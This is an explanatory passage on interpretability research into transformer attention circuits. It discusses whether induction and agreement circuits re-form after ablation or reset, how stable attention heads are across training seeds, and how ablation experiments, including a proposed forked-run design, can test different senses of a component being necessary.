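Van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that two of the ten runs had sudden increases in training loss. Yao and colleagues found that the agreement circuit changed at the same time, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Nobody planned these increases or chose which components they would affect, but training continued afterwards, as it does in a re-formation experiment.

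In seed 3, the model could still make verbs agree, but the circuit spread over more neurons and then became sparse again. In seed 4, the model lost much of this ability and relearned it, and the circuit was still spread over many neurons when training ended.

| Run | Neurons in the set at step 50,000 | Neurons at step 143,000 | Neurons in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 3 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Seed 4 | 35 | 255 | 1 |

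The other eight runs show what would probably have happened in seeds 3 and 4 without the setbacks. In each of the eight, almost every neuron in the smaller of the two sets was also in the larger one. The total across these runs was 139 of 142 neurons (98%), compared with 1 of 47 in the two runs with setbacks. The computation in seeds 3 and 4 therefore seems to have returned in different neurons, and ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the change.

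The evidence is weaker for heads. The top head changed in both runs with setbacks, but it also changed in four of the eight without them. The comparison uses only steps 2,000 and 143,000, so the top head in seeds 3 and 4 could have changed long before the loss rose.

Seed 4 also provides a rough test of whether a circuit re-forms faster than it first formed. The set had 160 neurons at step 18,000 of its original training, and 255 about 20,000 steps after the setback. The circuit therefore became sparse no faster the second time, which counts somewhat against the third explanation. But learning rates are usually lower late in training, so the weights may have moved less with each step. The comparison also measures how concentrated the circuit was, and the model may have relearned the behaviour much sooner.

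Both runs fit the explanation based on the data, since learning agreement still helped the model predict the training text after the setbacks. It is unclear whether the new neurons already contributed a little before the loss rose, as the redundancy explanation predicts. The setbacks may also have disturbed the whole network, so these runs are only indirect evidence of what would happen after removing a few heads.

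### Would another run use the same heads?

An experimenter might use a second training run with a different seed as the comparison. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how similar the heads in such runs are. They trained each of 26 small language model designs from different random initial weights, 50 times for designs with two, four or eight layers and five times for those with 12.

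For every head $h$ in one run, they looked for its closest match in the same layer of each other run. If $\bar s(h,j)$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads $h$ and $j$ over a set of prompts, and there are $N$ runs, the stability of head $h$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{other runs}}\;\max_j\,\bar s(h,j)$$

A head whose best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a stability of 0.7.

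In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing heads to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The true agreement may be lower than these scores, because two heads in one run can have the same best match in another.

Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update, made heads more stable in the deeper models while barely changing how well those models predicted text. The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were, but Bali and colleagues measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Models may therefore reach similar intermediate results through different heads, as the Pythia models did at different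 points in training.

Given these results, a run with a different seed is a poor comparison for a removal experiment. If a circuit sits in heads 5.2 and 5.6 after a removal and in 5.1 and 5.4 in a run with another seed, the two models may have differed from the start, so the comparison run has to begin from the same checkpoint as the removal run.

### Why a new head needs an untouched run

As a hypothetical example, a circuit has ten heads at step 50,000. If training simply continues, four of those heads will leave by step 70,000 and four others will join.

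Suppose someone masks five of the ten heads at step 50,000 and keeps them masked. Two of the other five leave, as they would have anyway, so three old heads remain. The circuit would then need seven new heads to return to its full size, but four would have joined even without the masking. Finding four or fewer new heads is therefore almost no evidence that any head replaced a masked one.

The strength of the evidence can be calculated. If each of the ten heads has an independent 40% chance of giving way to another, the chance of at least one new head without any removal is

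$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$$

Even if replacement always produced a new head, finding at least one would raise the odds of replacement by a factor of only $1/0.994 \approx 1.006$. Seven or more new heads would be stronger evidence, since ordinary turnover would produce that many only about 5% of the time. This calculation requires the 40% figure, which an experimenter can measure with an untouched run from the same checkpoint. Real heads probably don't change independently, so several untouched runs would better show the normal range.

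The untouched run also shows which heads would have joined without the removal. If four of the seven new heads also join in that run, only the other three are good candidates for replacements. Timing can provide further evidence, because a removal might speed up a change already under way. A head that joins at step 52,000 in the run with the removal but at step 65,000 in the untouched run probably joined earlier because of the removal. For these comparisons, both runs should use the same training text in the same order.

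Turnover also affects claims about re-formation in place. Suppose the experimenter resets the five heads instead of masking them, and three are back in the circuit by step 70,000. At 40% turnover, about two of the five would have left the circuit without the reset, so the two missing heads don't show that the reset had a permanent effect.

Measuring soon after a removal makes it easier to distinguish the removal's effects from ordinary turnover. Head 13.7 in Pythia 1B took about 13,000 steps to rise from a minor role to the main one, so a new main head that appeared within a few hundred steps of a removal would be harder to attribute to turnover. But some natural changes are sudden, as with head 4.6 in the 160-million-parameter model, so even a short experiment would need a run with no removal in addition to any other controls.

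## What an ablation can show about necessity

Researchers often call attention heads necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when those heads are ablated. "Necessary" can express four different claims, and if the behaviour returns with further training, that counts against only some of them.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

| Kind of necessity | Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
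| At a checkpoint | The behaviour fails when this ablation removes the heads | Ablate the heads, and matched random heads for comparison |
| Within fixed weights | No other components in the same weights can carry the behaviour | Ablate the heads, then search the rest of the network for a backup |
| Under retraining | No replacement is reachable within a stated training budget | Mask the heads, continue training and measure the behaviour again |
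| For development | The ability can't develop unless the circuit forms | Prevent the circuit from forming throughout training |

Necessity at a checkpoint and necessity under retraining both compare losses. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss on a test of the behaviour, and let $\theta \setminus S$ be the weights $\theta$ with the heads $S$ ablated. $R$ is a random set of heads matched to $S$ in size and layers, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts. At the checkpoint $\theta_0$, the heads are necessary if

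$$L(\theta_0 \setminus S) - L(\theta_0 \setminus R) \ge \delta$$

To test necessity under retraining, the experimenter trains two copies for $T$ more steps, with $S$ masked in one and $R$ masked in the other. If the copies end with weights $\theta_T^S$ and $\theta_T^R$, the condition is

$$L(\theta_T^S \setminus S) - L(\theta_T^R \setminus R) \ge \delta$$

The invented losses below show how heads can meet one condition and fail the other, with $\delta = 1$ and $T = 5{,}000$.

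| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint, group ablated | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Loss at the checkpoint, random heads ablated | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss after 5,000 steps, group masked | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Loss after 5,000 steps, random heads masked | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Group A is necessary at the checkpoint, but further training replaces it. Ablating Group B has almost no effect at the checkpoint because the model hasn't learned the behaviour yet, but if Group B is masked during training, the model doesn't learn it within 5,000 steps.

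If a model recovers after an ablation, a replacement was reachable. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that none was, because another learning rate or a longer run might have succeeded. For example, *Mode Dynamics* (2026) removed selected directions from every gradient while small networks learned an induction task. The runs stopped at step 10,000, and the paper notes that they can't show whether the networks would eventually have recovered.

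### Showing that heads matter at a checkpoint

Even the simplest of these claims is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that existing code meant to ablate single heads in GPT-2 instead zeroed part of the attention block's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by that point, so the code removed a little of every head's contribution.

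Huang compared this with a correct ablation, which zeroes a head's output before the mixing. Both methods were tested on a copying task in which GPT-2 small reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, then has to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

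The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its accuracy. On an arithmetic task it scored 0.0%, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the chosen five. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen heads' average drop.

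The ablation is good evidence that the five heads matter for copying at this checkpoint, but not that they are specific to copying. Ablating them also hurt arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, which could be chance ($p = 0.078$), and in a larger rerun the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where an ordinary induction head can't work. They may supply information that many tasks need.

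A random control can hide a real effect if it shares heads with the group being tested. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, one control for the 443-head group in Pythia-2.8B drew its heads from the same layers, but the group was so large that 222 of the control's heads also belonged to it. Ablating this control removed 90.5% of the gain from repetition, almost as much as ablating the group itself, whereas ablating the control with no shared heads had little effect.

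An ablation result also applies only to the checkpoint tested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of heads through training on a task with repeated names. In one model, a set of heads harmed performance early in training but later improved it, so ablating those heads at an early and a late checkpoint would have supported opposite conclusions.

### Circuits that many tasks share

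Ablating a circuit may damage a behaviour only because it damages almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

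Their measure of necessity subtracts the effect of removing random components:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model's accuracy is 90% when intact, 30% with the circuit ablated, and 75% with a random control ablated instead, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Without the random control, the circuit would seem to account for (90 − 30) / 90, or two thirds, of the model's performance.

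The circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the components that mattered for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit (78.4% with a second search method). Most circuits were also necessary by this measure, but they were barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit (5.4 points with the second method).

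Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

With the first search method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The same overlap between the original circuit and one found after retraining would therefore be weak evidence that the original had returned, because the new circuit might contain little more than the components that every task uses. Most of these shared components were MLP blocks, so comparing only the attention heads would be more informative.

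Researchers should use the same method to search for the circuit before and after retraining. Two methods applied to the same task in the same model produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, so switching methods could make an unchanged circuit appear to have moved.

A high prefix-matching score does not show that a model needs an attention head to learn from examples in the prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt this ability more than ablating random heads did. The relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text.

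The researchers conclude that the added sequences spread induction over more heads, which made the strongest ones less necessary. After a reset, training could likewise rebuild the circuit as many weak heads. Ablating the strongest few would then have less effect than before, even if the model copies equally well.

### Searching the same weights for a backup

An experimenter who removes heads one at a time can easily miss a backup. In a small model described in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating four first-layer heads separately lowered accuracy from 0.843 to between 0.596 and 0.831, and the four drops add up to 0.366. Ablating the four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692, to 0.151, while ablating four other heads from the same layer made almost no difference. So when only one of the four was removed, the others partly compensated for it.

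Even removing a whole group doesn't show whether components outside it could perform the same function. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched for such a backup in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied how a model predicts whether a person or a thing comes next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" to a word such as "storm".

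Each prompt's score is the average logit of several hundred words for people minus the average logit of a similar number of words for things. A set of connections is tested by running the model on the "flooded" prompt while giving those connections their values from the "inspected" prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two prompts' scores that this restores. If the flooded prompt scores −1, the inspected prompt scores 2, and the test raises −1 to 1.55, faithfulness is 2.55 / 3 = 0.85.

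In each model, the researchers removed the smallest circuit they had tested that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, then searched the remaining connections for another. The best circuit they found reached at most 0.0004. When they removed only the 20 strongest connections, the best remaining circuit reached between 0.016 and 0.056. Removing other sets of 20 connections left a faithfulness of at least 0.58.

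Punzo and colleagues conclude that no strong, compact backup existed. They caution that a backup might exist in a much larger and more widely spread set of connections, or might appear with other data or another measure of success. They searched only with prompts the model had already completed as intended.

The search may also have removed information that any backup would need. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important, and it probably carries much of the information about the verb. Without it, a later component capable of choosing between people and things might have too little information to do so. A search for backups is more informative if it removes the components that make the decision and leaves their inputs intact, as the ablation of GPT-2's name movers did.

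The researchers did not train the models again, so a replacement might still have formed.

### Preventing a circuit from forming

Ablating a finished circuit can't show whether the model needed it in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this with grammar in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, BERT suddenly develops heads that attend between grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Soon after, it becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

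The researchers added a penalty for attention between related words:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. With this penalty throughout training, the specialised heads did not form and the more complex grammatical abilities did not emerge.

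This is much stronger evidence of developmental necessity than an ablation of a finished model. However, the penalty discouraged attention between related words in every head, so the model may have needed access to those words without needing a few specialised heads to provide it.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Chen and colleagues lifted it after 3,000 steps, the model did better than an ordinary one for a while. When they kept it past about step 6,000, by which time the model had begun to rely on another strategy, the specialised attention stayed blocked long after they lifted it. The model was then training on the same text and with the same loss as an ordinary one, so the training signal was not enough to produce the structure quickly. This evidence that the path of training matters is indirect, because the experiment did not remove a finished circuit.

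### Supplying one part of the circuit another way

The change to the architecture that let one-layer models learn from their context, mentioned earlier, shows how a part can be necessary in one network but not in another. Olsson and colleagues gave every head $h$ a trainable number $\alpha^h$ and mixed the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

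The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0.1 and the sequence is K L M N K, the key at position 2 is one tenth L and nine tenths K. A query for K at position 5 then strongly matches the key at position 2, so the head can copy L from there without relying on another head.

A separate previous-token head is therefore necessary only if nothing else puts the previous token into the keys.

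The researchers consider the result moderately strong evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models, and weak evidence that they do in large ones. Mixed keys might also make other useful computations easier. The experiment compares networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show that a circuit that had already formed would return after being removed.

### Does a return show that the heads were never necessary?

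Two interpretations of re-formation need qualification. One is that the removed component was never necessary, since the model could do without it. The other is that the computation is necessary and only its location can vary.

Group A was necessary at the checkpoint, and later training doesn't change that result, so "never" is too strong. The circuit's return after 5,000 steps is evidence against necessity under retraining only if the old heads stay out of use. If the circuit re-forms in the same heads, nobody has shown that the model could work without them. A return in other heads is better evidence, especially if the old heads are still masked.

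A circuit re-forming in other heads also provides little evidence about how the original circuit developed, because the new heads may rely on embeddings or previous-token information that the model learned alongside it. The small image-labelling networks discussed earlier provide more direct evidence. Each of eight heads could learn the task when it was the only active head in its layer, so no particular head had to become an induction head.

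The computation is necessary at a general level. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, only a token's first occurrence shows what comes next, and only attention can move that information to a later position, so some head has to carry it. This follows from the task and the architecture, without any ablation.

Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction in GPT-2. In the sequence K L M N K, a head at position 5 finds the earlier K at position 1 and copies its position number. An induction head then attends to the next position, 2, and copies L. This head attends to the same token as an ordinary induction head, so it can have the same prefix-matching score, but it doesn't need a previous-token head.

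Suppose someone resets GPT-2's previous-token heads and training restores copying through position numbers. The score recovers and the final head looks the same, but copying did not require marking each position with the previous token. The experimenter could ablate the previous-token heads again to find out which algorithm the model uses. If copying survives, the model no longer relies on those heads, and ablating the heads that find earlier copies of the current token should stop the copying.

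We can test the claim that the same computation returned in a new location only if we specify which steps must return. If any process that produces the right answer counts as the same computation, no experiment could show that the computation was unnecessary.

### An experiment that separates the three explanations

To find out why a circuit returns, an experimenter could make several copies of a model checkpoint that has a working induction circuit and change one factor in each copy. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. All the copies should then train on the same text, in the same order and at the same learning rate.

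In the main run, the experimenter resets the induction heads to new random values and leaves everything else unchanged. Recovery is complete when the loss on repeated random tokens is close to that of an untouched copy at the same training step. The table lists comparisons with this run. In it, "reward" means the reward for copying, and weak heads have a low but real prefix-matching score.

| Change to the main run | If the result differs | If it doesn't differ |
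|---|---|---|
| Reset matched random heads instead | Losing the circuit had a specific effect | The main run may show only general recovery from damage |
| Withhold the reward | A return only with the reward means that the data drive it | Something other than this reward rebuilds the circuit |
| Reset the weak heads too | A slower return means that redundancy helped | Weak heads did not affect the speed |
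| Reset the previous-token heads too | A slower return means that the surviving half made the circuit easier to find | Training can quickly replace that half as well |
| Clear the optimiser's state for the reset heads | Stored gradients affect the speed or place of the return | Stored gradients matter little |
| Reset nothing | Heads that join only in the main run may be replacements | New heads may be ordinary turnover |

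The runs that also reset weak or previous-token heads need controls that reset the same number of unrelated heads. The run without the reward should use the neutral mask described earlier, not HAPAX, and an untouched copy should train with the same mask as a control.

Comparing how quickly the circuit returns with how quickly it first forms requires one more model, trained with the neutral mask from the start and switched to the ordinary loss at the step where the other copies begin. If this model's induction circuit takes much longer to form than the removed circuit takes to return, something left over from the old circuit speeds up the return. If both take equally long, general training is enough to explain the speed.

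Suppose that the experiment gives the following results.

| Run | Steps until copying returns or forms |
|---|---|
| Induction heads reset | 300 |
| Unrelated heads reset as well | 350 |
| Weak heads reset as well | 900 |
| Previous-token heads reset as well | 2,400 |
| No earlier reward for copying | 2,800 |
| Induction heads reset, reward withheld | No return in 10,000 |

All three explanations would then be partly right. The circuit would need the reward to return, and both groups of surviving heads would make it return faster. The previous-token heads would matter most, since resetting them removes most of the speedup over first formation.

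Other results would be harder to interpret. If resetting the weak heads and resetting the previous-token heads each made little difference, either group might be enough on its own, and another run would have to reset both to test this. If copying returned without the reward, the experimenter would need to check whether the same heads serve another task that training still rewards.

Random variation would limit how firm the conclusions could be. Huang could draw 1,000 random sets of heads because each draw reused measurements from single ablations, but here every draw needs a new training run. The smallest $p$-value that $B$ random runs can give is $1/(B+1)$, when none of them matches the result for the circuit heads, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random runs.

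A final run could mask the induction heads throughout retraining instead of resetting them. If copying returned, the old heads would not be necessary for its recovery. New ablations would then show which heads had replaced them and whether the model still used previous-token information.
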